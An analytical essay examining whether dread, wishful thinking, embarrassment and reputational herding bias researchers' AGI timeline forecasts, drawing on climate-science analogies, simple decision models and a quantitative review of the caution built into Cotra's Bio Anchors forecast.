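In 2019, Krakovna cited Yoshua Bengio as one of the prominent researchers who said AGI was far away. Bengio changed his mind four years later. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalls that he used to think human-level AI was decades to centuries off. He had read a draft of Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of AI. He understood the argument but didn't take in what it meant for his own career, and carried on, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was more impressed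 than reassured, and he came to believe with 90% confidence that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

Bengio thinks it is human nature to brush aside thoughts of AI's dangers or to find "comfort in reassuring arguments". Writing about his 20-month-old grandchild, he says that on some days he wishes he could brush the thoughts aside himself. He told TIME that recognizing the danger was like hearing that you had been building a bomb all your life. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he explains that he set out the arguments partly because "I would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He adds that if we are lucky, superhuman AI will take many more decades.

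Bengio wanted a later date but forecast an early one anyway. His previous forecast may have been too comfortable, but dread of AGI is a poor explanation for it, because by his own account he hardly felt any before 2023. He did have a motive to keep believing that his life's work was good. That motive affects people who build AI more than those trying to prevent harm from it. The incompetence of the systems in his laboratory, compared with people, also gave him an ordinary reason for the previous forecast.

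*Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is closer to the question because its author already took the risk seriously. The author had resisted believing both that timelines were fairly short and that the risk was high, and listed bad reasons for the resistance. One was wanting children and finding it hard to accept that AI would be the most likely thing to kill them young. Another was sadness that AI safety work might do far more good than the charity and animal welfare work that had drawn the author to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

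The author also noticed a habit of distrusting anyone who worried about AI: AI experts because the conclusion suited them, and everyone else because they weren't experts. Such self-examination was one of Alexander's exceptions, and it seems to have worked here, since the author grew more confident over time that some of the hesitations were unjustified. The list doesn't show whether those hesitations had affected the author's forecast dates or only the estimate of risk.

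People can also accept an early date without feeling much about it. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, another writer on the forum describes finding the case for extinction intellectually convincing in 2022, although "it didn't feel that real". That changed only after a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone who accepts the argument but feels little dread has little reason to adjust a forecast for relief. But the writer also admits being "pretty skeptical" deep down that such a disaster could happen within a few years. A survey might have recorded either view, depending on its wording.

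Other safety researchers say they would like AGI to come later. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, held after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users in August 2025. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year, and they were somewhat relieved. "Thank God we have more time," said Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher. Their relief shows that they wanted more time, but not that they gave the disappointing model too much weight, since someone with no preference would also have moved to a later date after an unimpressive release.

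Kokotajlo has also called for more time. In July 2026 his group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, and he told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare. Yet three months earlier, in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. The change came partly from new measurements and partly from his own judgement. He had previously thought that an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. If dread were guiding his choices, he could easily have kept the three-year requirement, which would have made his forecast later.

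That doesn't prove he is free of the bias, since without the dread he might have moved even earlier. Mowshowitz suspects something similar in others, complaining that many of the people who shortened their timelines in November 2026 should have done so months before, when AI companies were already describing their internal progress. A wish for more time could explain the delay, but so could a reasonable distrust of companies that profit from sounding impressive.

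### A ten-year project and a three-year timeline

A researcher who doesn't dread AGI may still want more time to finish her work. Suppose she can choose between two projects, each useful only if she finishes it before AGI arrives. The slow one takes ten years and is worth 10 points, and the quick one takes two years and is worth 3. If her median forecast for AGI is ten years away, and AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, the slow project has an expected value of 5 points and the quick one about 2.6. With a median of three years, the slow project falls to about 1 point and the quick one to about 1.9. If she has spent her career learning to do the slow project, she has a reason to prefer the later median.

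But she gains only if AGI does come later, or if she cares about something besides preventing harm. If she plans for ten years and AGI arrives in three, she will have an unfinished project and will have missed the chance to do the quick one. A researcher who cared only about the outcome would want her forecast to be right. The temptation to expect AGI later comes from the project's other benefits, such as interesting work, a reputation and not having to start again as a beginner.

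People who expect AGI in 20 years will sensibly choose long projects, so researchers with slow agendas would give later forecasts in a survey even if nobody's agenda had influenced their forecast. To tell whether agendas influence forecasts, someone would have to ask researchers for their timelines before they chose a project and again afterwards.

Researchers can also have a legitimate reason to plan for a later date than they expect. *When you plan according to your AI timelines, should you put…* gives extra weight to futures in which humanity survives. It estimates that in more than 80% of the futures where people build AGI that does what they intend, they first gain over five years, through an agreement to wait or with help from a more limited AI. If early and late arrival are equally likely, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving early arrival and a 40% chance of surviving late arrival,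 then late arrival accounts for 80% of the futures in which humanity survives. A researcher might therefore reasonably choose a project suited to late arrival while forecasting only a 50% chance of it.

The author calls the resulting dates "effective timelines" and proposes using them for some kinds of planning. Anyone who repeats them as a forecast will give dates that are too late. A researcher who plans around 2045 every day could make this mistake without noticing, and so could a journalist who asks her what year she is preparing for.

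A contributor to *Broad Timelines*, a discussion on the same forum, favours the opposite adjustment, aiming work at short timelines. This is partly because the contributor thinks short timelines are fairly likely, and puts a 50% chance on the full automation of AI research within five years. But the contributor also gives two reasons that don't depend on which date is most likely. The near future is easier to plan for because it resembles the present, and an early arrival would be more dangerous. A planner who follows this advice could start quoting dates that are too early.

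Some people have given up plans that needed a lot of time when they came to expect AI sooner. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), a magazine article, quotes Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as saying that "we've run out of time" to develop adequate technical safeguards. He said that all that remained was to raise the alarm. Soares kept the early date and dropped the technical plan, the opposite of what we would expect if wanting more time for research had pushed his forecast later. But people who give up a plan in public are easier to find than people who quietly keep one and come to believe they have time for it.

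In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks the median for superintelligence may now be early 2028 unless someone slows progress. He says most people in nontechnical AI safety roles have plans that are unlikely to produce results in the next 6 to 12 months, and that they should probably lobby AI companies or governments for a slowdown instead. If he is right about their plans, some of these people may be keeping a later date because it suits their work. Others may have looked at the same evidence and disagreed with his median.

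People who need more time can also campaign for it without changing their forecasts. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) responded to a post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Speaking for the AI Futures Project, Lifland said that many years of slowdown were necessary to make the risk very small. He called for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an international deal, rather than concluding that the slowdown would happen by itself.

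### Reasons to want an early date

People campaigning for a pause have an incentive to predict AGI sooner, because a pause sounds more urgent if AGI is two years away. Technical researchers can have this incentive too. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* admits that it would be nice if the risk were real, because the author's work might then decide whether the universe ended up lifeless or full of happiness, and calls this "fertile ground for motivated reasoning". The wish to do such important work could also lead researchers to shorten their timelines, since people who expect AGI after they retire can't easily imagine themselves preventing the disaster.

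In the toy model, we can subtract a term S·q for the satisfaction a safety researcher gets from thinking her work is urgent. Her belief is then q = p − (A − S)/(2C). With the earlier numbers, a satisfaction of 0.15 raises her belief from 0.3 to 0.45, close to the truth, and a satisfaction of 0.3 raises it past the truth to 0.6. So we can't tell which way her forecast leans just from knowing that she dreads AGI.

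The incentive to see AI as urgent may be weaker than it looks. Russell told Obsolete that the case for worrying about AI "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner said that lots of people should be working on AGI if it were possible at any time in the next 30 years. Someone who agrees with them can feel that her work matters a great deal even if her median forecast is 2045, and moving the forecast to 2029 would make the work seem only a little more important.

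Others want AGI because they hope to benefit from it. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and sums this up as "if no one builds it, everyone dies". A person who hopes that AI will cure ageing has a motive to believe it will come within her lifetime. This hope may not be a weaker influence than dread, even though wishful thinking disappeared in the laboratory when people stood to gain. The Amsterdam group found that describing the same money as a loss brought wishful thinking back, and the slogan describes life without superintelligence as a loss.

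Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, suspected that fear of AI keeps AGI looking close. A friend had compared talk about the threat to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually loops. Valentine guessed that in 2028 people would admit that timelines were a little longer than expected, then say that AGI was still just around the corner. A few months later, most of the people Obsolete interviewed said something very similar. By November 2026, however, many forecasters had moved their dates earlier in response to METR's report on Anthropic. An emotional loop could explain why people always feel that AGI is close, but it can't explain METR's measurements.

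## Does fear of seeming alarmist lead researchers to give later dates?

Unlike dread, embarrassment depends on what other people think, so it can change the date a forecaster gives without changing the date she believes. If her colleagues think talk of imminent AGI is hysterical, she may expect AGI in 10 years but tell them 20. Krakovna and Christiano both said in 2019 that AI researchers looked down on early dates. This attitude is much older than deep learning, and it grew out of forecasts that really were too early.

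### How broken promises made AI researchers cautious

Many of AI's founders, who met at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, predicted that machines would match human intelligence within a generation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for a British research council and found that no part of it had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. The British government stopped funding AI at most universities. *AI winter*, an archived encyclopedia article, lists other setbacks. DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut back its funding for academic AI in 1973 and 1974. The market for Lisp machines, computers built to run AI programs, collapsed in 1987, and a large Pentagon computing programme cancelled new spending on AI in 1988.

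Some researchers saw the second winter coming and, in a public debate at their association's 1984 meeting, used the new term "AI winter" for a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and funders then cut budgets. Such cuts hurt careful researchers as well as boastful ones, so everyone in the field had a reason to avoid giving bold dates and to discourage colleagues from giving them.

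*Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* (Markoff, 2005) reported that at the field's low point, some computer scientists avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like dreamers. Markoff was writing about AI's long record of disappointment after a Stanford team's robot car drove itself 132 miles through the Nevada desert in 2005. In *Winning car needs no driver*, a newspaper article from about that time, Alan Mackworth, then president of the main association of AI researchers, also recalled that "people were embarrassed to call themselves AI researchers," though he thought the name was coming back.

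The term "AGI" stayed embarrassing for longer. OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that people had thought the founders were insane when they announced in 2015 that they would work on AGI. Successful founders like to recall being doubted, so his account deserves somewhat less weight, but it is consistent with what Christiano and Krakovna said at the time.

A researcher who calls her work "machine learning" to avoid embarrassment may not have changed her timeline. How embarrassment could change the date she gives depends on how much a forecast that is too early would harm her, compared with one that is too late.

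### When an early date costs more than a late one

Suppose a forecaster has to name a single date, *r* years from now. She loses *a* units of reputation for each year the date turns out to be too early, and *b* units for each year it turns out to be too late. Let F(r) be her private probability that AGI arrives within *r* years.

Now suppose she considers naming a date one year later. If AGI turns out to arrive after her date, which has probability 1 − F(r), the change saves her *a*. If AGI arrives before it, the change costs her *b*. She should keep moving the date back until the expected saving equals the expected cost:

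a·(1 − F(r)) = b·F(r)

which gives

F(r) = a/(a + b)

If a researcher expects a penalty of a for each year her date is too early and b for each year it is too late, she minimizes her expected penalty by giving the a/(a + b) quantile of her private timeline. If the two penalties are equal, she gives her median. If the penalty for an early date is three times as large, so that a = 3b, she gives her 75th percentile.

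The size of the delay depends on how uncertain she is. Suppose her median is 10 years and her timeline is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation of that logarithm is 1, her 75th percentile is 10 × e^0.674, or about 20 years. The table shows what she would say for other values.

| Cost of a year too early, relative to a year too late | Percentile she gives | Answer if fairly sure (log standard deviation 0.5) | Answer if very unsure (log standard deviation 1) |
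|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 25th | 7 years | 5 years |
| Equal | 50th | 10 years | 10 years |
| 3 times | 75th | 14 years | 20 years |
| 9 times | 90th | 19 years | 36 years |

Unequal blame would hardly change the forecast date of an eclipse, because astronomers know it to the second. AI timelines are much more uncertain, so unequal blame could shift them more. The typical expert's uncertainty on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel falls between the last two columns.

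A reader who knew the penalties *a* and *b* that a researcher faces could infer her median from the date she gives, but nobody has measured them for AI researchers. A survey that asks for several percentiles gives her less room to shift her forecast, because she can't choose which one to present as her answer.

Researchers also have an incentive to give late dates because the blame for a wrong one usually comes later. If a researcher says 2030 and AGI hasn't arrived, critics can quote her in 2031, when she probably still has the same job. If she says 2060, they can't prove her wrong until AGI arrives or 2060 passes, and by 2060 she may have retired. She can still be embarrassed sooner if she supports the late date by naming tasks she says AI won't manage for decades, and a new model manages one of them.

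### Wrong in good company

In 1990, the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein described a different reputational pressure. They were explaining why managers copy one another's investments, but their argument also applies to forecasts. People judge a forecaster partly by whether she was right and partly by whether she agreed with other experts. Competent experts tend to read the same evidence in the same way, so a forecaster who disagrees with the others looks incompetent.

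A simplified example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half of all forecasters are competent and half are guessing. The competent ones all reach the same answer, which is right 80% of the time, while each guesser is right half the time. Alice has already said that AGI will come after 2040, and Beth speaks next. Once the truth is known, observers assume that both women said what they believed and estimate the chance that Beth is competent.

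| | Alice was right | Alice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Beth agreed with her | 65% | 46% |
| Beth disagreed with her | 13% | 53% |

If Alice and Beth were both wrong, the evidence may have misled two competent people. If only Beth was wrong, they can't both be competent, and Alice is more likely to be. Beth gains 7 percentage points by disagreeing with Alice when Alice is wrong, but loses 52 by disagreeing when Alice is right. If she cares only about her reputation, she should agree unless she is at least 88% sure that Alice is wrong.

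Economists call this pressure reputational herding, and it can shorten forecasts as easily as it lengthens them. It pulls people toward what respected forecasters have already said. In 2019 that was usually a late date, but in a company whose founders expect AGI in two years, the same pressure would produce early dates. It also makes agreement less informative, because if ten professors say "not for decades" and nine of them are copying the first, a reader has learned only one professor's opinion.

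### Waiting for a fire alarm

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), by Machine Intelligence Research Institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known essay on embarrassment and AGI. It begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real students, and five of the groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

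Yudkowsky argues that each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and saw only people trying to look calm. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke because most alarms are false. He thought AGI would have no such alarm. Researchers could argue about what every sign meant, and most would keep saying that AGI was far away until just before someone built it.

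He asks readers who feel too uncertain to act to imagine that they put a 50% chance on AGI within some number of years, and that everyone else on Earth agrees and thinks it proper to prepare. If their hesitation disappears, it came from worry about other people's opinions.

Yudkowsky's evidence that researchers behave like the students is a conference panel where most of the famous members agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists tentatively suggested putting away dishes without breaking any, and scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Within a few months, researchers had raised the score on the puzzles to about 70%. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who can rule out AGI for decades should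 easily be able to name something AI cannot do within two years, and concluded that the panel's earlier confidence had been a way to dampen hype and win applause.

That last step is weaker than it sounds. Suppose AGI requires 20 abilities, and each has an independent 90% chance of being ready by some date. The chance that all 20 are ready is 12%, so a panellist could be 88% sure that AGI won't exist by then without being able to name any ability that will probably be missing.

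Yudkowsky also blames social expectations for a discrepancy in an earlier AI Impacts survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task within 44 years, but they gave the same chance for every occupation only within 121 years. Embarrassment doesn't explain this gap well, since both questions sound equally like science fiction.

His historical examples can also be explained without embarrassment. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before they achieved it. His brother was unlikely to think him a crank for being optimistic about their own project. People can give dates that are far too late simply because they don't yet see how to build the thing.

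Grace (2021), the lead researcher at AI Impacts, points out in a reply to Yudkowsky that Latané and Darley preferred another explanation of their own experiment. They thought that people surrounded by calm faces fail to interpret the smoke as dangerous in the first place. If Yudkowsky is right, researchers' private forecasts are earlier than their public ones, and an anonymous survey might uncover them. A survey would find no such hidden forecasts if Latané and Darley are right, because the calm of colleagues would have changed what researchers believe.

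Grace also doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky says. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, an alarm rang as well, and the person sitting with actors still stayed in the room. She thinks people usually come to take a danger seriously as evidence builds up and a few of them accept the embarrassment of speaking early, which makes it easier for others to follow. In her view, fear of looking scared slows this down but doesn't stop it.

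Grace's account fits the years since then better. Yudkowsky expected that people might not feel free to say "maybe 10 years" until the signs were blatant, very soon before the end. By 2025 the heads of AI companies were openly predicting less than 10 years. He could still be right if the end is very near, as some of those executives believe.

Later research suggests that the presence of other people does have an effect, but usually a smaller one than in the smoke-filled room study. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* describes a 1981 review in which people on their own helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53% in groups. Most of this research is about helping a stranger, where people may do nothing because they expect someone else to act rather than because they fear embarrassment. Company can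 also make people bolder. In one study, women who watched footage of a man attacking a woman said they would be more likely to intervene if they were with other women. A researcher's willingness to give an early date may likewise depend on who else is present.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Climate science provides a better test of whether researchers err toward caution, because climate scientists have made dated predictions for decades and can compare them with measurements. Climate sceptics often accuse these scientists of exaggerating to win attention and funding, much as Taylor accused AI forecasters. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues reviewed several comparisons in *Climate change prediction* (2013) and concluded that the scientists had more often predicted too little change than too much.

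Most of the predictions came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the United Nations. Its 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. Summer sea ice in the Arctic also shrank faster than the models in the 2007 report had simulated. The temperature projections were more accurate, and the IPCC's first report had predicted too much warming.

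Scientists tend to demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one, because they value restraint and distrust emotion. Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They also found it in the debate over whether a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, which had no obvious political stakes. Some geologists resisted the idea partly because it was so dramatic.

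Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists about an episode in which NASA researchers were criticized for a dramatic warning. In January 1992 the researchers found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole might open that spring. The rest of the winter was unexpectedly warm, so the hole didn't form. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, a scientist at another government agency hinted that this was "Chicken Little research", and NASA decided to issue no more press releases until it had a complete story. The chemistry behind the warning was sound, and a hole did open over the Arctic in 2011. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for being too undramatic, so in the quantile model *a* was much larger than *b*.

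Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than those in its report. This is the most direct evidence of a gap between private and public forecasts, though it is one man's impression of what his colleagues thought.

A choice of method can make a forecast more cautious, as it did in the IPCC's 2007 projection of sea level. The IPCC knew that ice sheets might start flowing into the sea faster, but its models handled this badly, so it left future changes in the flow out of its numbers and projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Soon afterward, individual scientists published estimates as high as 2 metres. An AI forecaster who leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up AI research, because she has no good way to model it, will likewise get a later date.

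Several of the authors told the interviewers that this was the best judgement they could make at the time. In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019) takes their side and calls such examples "weak tea" as evidence for the theory. He thinks they show a preference for numbers over qualitative reasoning. He adds that some scientists are happy to be dramatic. A few did little more than extend a curve to predict that Arctic sea ice would soon disappear. Schmidt and others criticised them because the claim had no physical basis, and he objects to the idea that such criticism comes from timidity. Another scientist, signing as Stefan, replied under the article that dramatic colleagues are exceptions. He wrote that staying in the moderate mainstream is much safer, because anyone who leaves it risks ridicule, public attacks and a loss of credibility.

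Brysse and colleagues considered whether climate scientists' underestimates came simply from staying close to one another, and rejected this because it should produce overestimates too. But that is true only if the group's average starts out about right. If respected scientists begin with an estimate that is too low, everyone who stays close to them will be too low. The underestimates are also connected, since a warmer ocean expands and melting ice sheets add water to it, so one mistake about heat or ice can look like several independent cases of caution.

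The theory probably applies better to AI professors than to AI companies. A company may attract investors by predicting AGI, an incentive that climate scientists don't have when they predict sea level rise.

### The fear of crying wolf

Safety researchers and campaigners have another reason to avoid early dates. A failed prediction could lose them public trust that they may need when the danger arrives. In the Obsolete interviews, Helen Toner worried that aggressive timelines were setting some safety advocates up for a boy-who-cried-wolf moment.

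A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 expects it not to have arrived by then, so its absence would be consistent with her forecast. But critics may remember only the year and unfairly count her as wrong. If she expects that, she has a reason to talk about her 80th-percentile date and leave out the 20th, or to say nothing about dates.

*Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy* (Oreskes and Lewandowsky, 2015) describes the same dispute in climate science. James Hansen, a climate modeller, warned that scientists' reluctance to speak about the danger contributes to inaction, while others answered that reticence protects their credibility. Hansen also thought that scientists feel the fear of raising a false alarm more immediately than the fear of doing too little in a real crisis. Shanklin worried that if scientists raise false alarms too often, nobody will believe them when the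 danger is real. Brysse and colleagues asked in reply what scientists are preserving their credibility for if they don't use it to warn people about real hazards.

Some people who worry about AI add that forecasters who predict doom will be embarrassed if the world survives the predicted date, but can't be vindicated if it doesn't, because nobody will be left to credit them. In the model, *b* is zero for such a forecaster, and the quantile a/(a + b) is 1. The safest date to give is then one so late that AGI is certain to arrive first, and giving no date is safer still.

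The argument works for predictions of extinction but not for predictions of AGI. If AGI arrives in 2029 and people survive for even a few years, everyone who said 2029 will have time to get credit for being right. Progress before AGI can also vindicate forecasters, as it did Todd. And someone who really expects extinction may not care much about her reputation.

Campaigners could also give a later date to keep their audience from despairing. A listener who is told that AGI is a year away may decide it's too late to do anything. Schmidt discusses a similar theory, that climate scientists play down the worst cases because fear discourages people from acting. He thinks the evidence for it is slim. For the theory to be true, the scientists would have to believe that the truth discourages people more than discovering a deception would, and they would have to express hope they don't feel.

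### Are early dates now the respectable ones?

The forecasts that count as normal have changed a great deal since 2019. Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, found that industry leaders and traditional sceptics now mostly expected human-level AI within 3 to 20 years. Toner contrasts this with an 8,500-word post from 2016 that defended a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. *Broad Timelines* gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, as an example of someone with long timelines, and his median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. In 2016, that would have been an ordinary date for human-level AI.

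A forecast can move because the evidence changed, even if the reputational penalties for being wrong did not. The reputational pressure has reversed only if predicting too late a date now hurts a forecaster's reputation more than predicting too early a one. If each year too late is penalized three times as heavily as each year too early, a forecaster with a private median of 10 years and wide uncertainty will say 5. She would have said 20 if the penalties were reversed, so the change in norms alone could take 15 years off her public forecast.

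The pressure seems to differ between communities. At AI companies, early dates are respectable. *Broad Timelines* quotes an early 2025 statement by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who expected AI comparable to a country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. An employee whose leader holds this view might find it awkward to say she expects AGI in 2050. People who expect later dates might also choose to work elsewhere, in which case the company's employees would agree with one another without anyone hiding a view.

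People who write about timelines online may blame forecasters for erring in either direction. Todd's critics thought his dates were too early, while Mowshowitz complained about people who took too long to shorten their timelines.

Early dates can still draw laughter in universities. In the forum discussion of Toner's essay, a reader objected that timelines had shortened only within tech circles. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room full of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes". This is a single anecdote from early 2025, and the physicists may have laughed because they knew how hard their work was. But a young physicist in that room who disagreed would have learned that her colleagues found the idea laughable.

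AI researchers have also objected to surveys about AGI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, from early 2024, reports complaints about the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer, partly because some assumed that someone would eventually build high-level machine intelligence. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, saying the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction.

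Refusals like Dietterich's could make a survey's dates too early. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 answered. Suppose half of the researchers expect AGI in 20 years and half in 60, so the true average is 40 years. If 20% of the first group and 10% of the second answer, the survey's average is 33 years. Disapproval of alarmism could therefore lead individual professors to give later dates in public while making the published average for their field earlier.

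In Washington, the respectable view changed within a year. Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he expected systems fitting the description of AGI within a couple of years, quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency. Later that year, after GPT-5 had disappointed many users, Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively proven wrong. Trump's term still had nearly three and a half years left, so Buchanan's forecast could still have come true, but an official who had repeated it in public would already have had to defend it.

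## Did caution lengthen the Bio Anchors forecast?

Bio Anchors is the usual name for a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Cotra published her spreadsheets, explained most of her choices, and said that in one place she had assumed slower progress than her main source suggested. Readers can therefore estimate how much this piece of caution lengthened her forecast.

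### How the forecast worked

Cotra forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation training such an AI would take with 2020 methods. She then projected how quickly developers could afford more computation and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Forecasters combine these two trends into "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. Her model's date is when effective compute reaches the amount she estimated.

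To estimate the requirement, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used six comparisons with biology, such as the computation in one human lifetime and in the whole of animal evolution. She gave most weight to three versions of a comparison between neural networks and the human brain, which use the formula

training computation = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the AI performs per second of thought, and P is the number of parameters, the values it adjusts as it learns. H is the "horizon", roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to find out whether an action worked. Training requires K·P^α horizons of experience.

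Cotra's central estimate of F was 10^16, but she thought H could be anything from one second to several years. A year has about 30 million seconds, so changing H alone moved her estimate of the training computation from about 10^31 operations to about 10^38. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, had taken about 10^23 operations.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the model gave a 46% chance that developers would be able to afford the computation by 2050. Cotra's overall median for transformative AI was also 2050. She moved it to 2040 in August 2022, and Scott Alexander guesses that it is now even earlier.

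### What the model got wrong

Nobody can calculate how early or late Cotra's forecast was until transformative AI arrives, but we can compare her inputs with what has happened since 2020. In 2023 Open Philanthropy published a successor model by Tom Davidson, which accounted for AI speeding up AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox wrote a report card on Davidson's model, using measurements by Epoch AI.

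Alexander relied on Crox's numbers in his February 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten. According to the review, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. Their biggest mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the measured rate was 200%.

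Alexander says the successor model gives a date of 2030 when Crox puts in the measured numbers. But by Crox's own account, correcting the growth rates only moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, he also had to lower the model's estimate of the effective compute AGI would need, which he did because he judged that the AI of 2024 could already automate 1 to 10% of AI research tasks. That judgement leaves as much room for motivated reasoning as any of Cotra's.

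### What the cautious adjustment cost

Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition programs released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less than AlexNet. The computation needed halved about every 16 months, a 1.68-fold improvement each year.

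Cotra thought this was probably too fast for transformative AI. Researchers can work directly on a simple image test, but they can't yet measure progress toward transformative AI that way, and transformative AI might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She therefore "shaded" the halving time up, to between 2 and 3.5 years depending on the biological comparison. That is an improvement of 22% to 41% a year, with Alexander's 30% near the middle. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would prefer to shade the other way.

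Alexander reports that later research found faster algorithmic progress on hard tasks, where researchers still have a lot to improve. This is the opposite of what she had argued, though her argument was reasonable. Matching AlexNet was easy by the standards of today's leading AI.

The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow a trillionfold (twelve orders of magnitude). Alexander gives this figure for the gap the model had to cover, and it is roughly the gap between GPT-3 and the middle of Cotra's range.

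| Assumption about algorithms | Improvement in algorithms per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, after shading | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Her main source, without shading | 1.68-fold | 4.7-fold | 18.0 |
| The fastest rate she cited (halving every 13 months) | 1.9-fold | 5.3-fold | 16.7 |
| Shading by the same factor in the other direction | 2.2-fold | 6.0-fold | 15.4 |
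| The measured rate, with her other inputs unchanged | 3.0-fold | 8.3-fold | 13.0 |
| All inputs as measured | 3.0-fold | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

The forecast was 9.9 years too long by this measure, and the shading accounts for 3.6 of those years. Even the fastest rate Cotra cited would have closed only half the gap. She had no published evidence in 2020 that algorithms were improving threefold a year, so most of her error about them came from a lack of data.

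The table probably makes the shading look more important than it was, because 3.6-fold growth seems too fast for Cotra's model. Growth that fast would have produced a median of about 2042, a decade earlier than the real one. From 2025, she expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and spending on the largest training run to double every 2 years. Her fastest assumed rate of algorithmic progress halved the computation required every 2 years. At that rate, effective compute would double 1.4 times a year, growing 2.6-fold. Crox puts the successor model's original growth at about 2.5-fold. Alexander also gives 3.6-fold as the measured growth in physical computation, before any improvement in algorithms, so he may have mixed up the two numbers.

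At 2.6-fold growth, twelve orders of magnitude take 28.5 years. Without the shading they take about 24, and at the measured rate about 12. The shading then explains roughly a quarter of the gap. (This is still only a rough estimate, since Cotra expected faster growth before 2025 and slower growth once spending approached 1% of GDP.)

### Other choices that moved the date

Cotra made other judgements that delayed the forecast. She set F ten times higher than her estimate for the human brain, because the AI designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain. In her model, an AI that performs ten times as many operations also has ten times as many parameters. If α is close to 1, training it takes nearly 100 times as much computation. At 2.6-fold annual growth, that adds almost five years, slightly more than the shading did.

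She also limited how much algorithms could improve in total. For a medium horizon, the limit was about a thousandfold by 2100. At the measured rate, algorithms would reach that limit in a little over six years. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, she also set aside a 10% probability that all six comparisons greatly underestimated the requirement.

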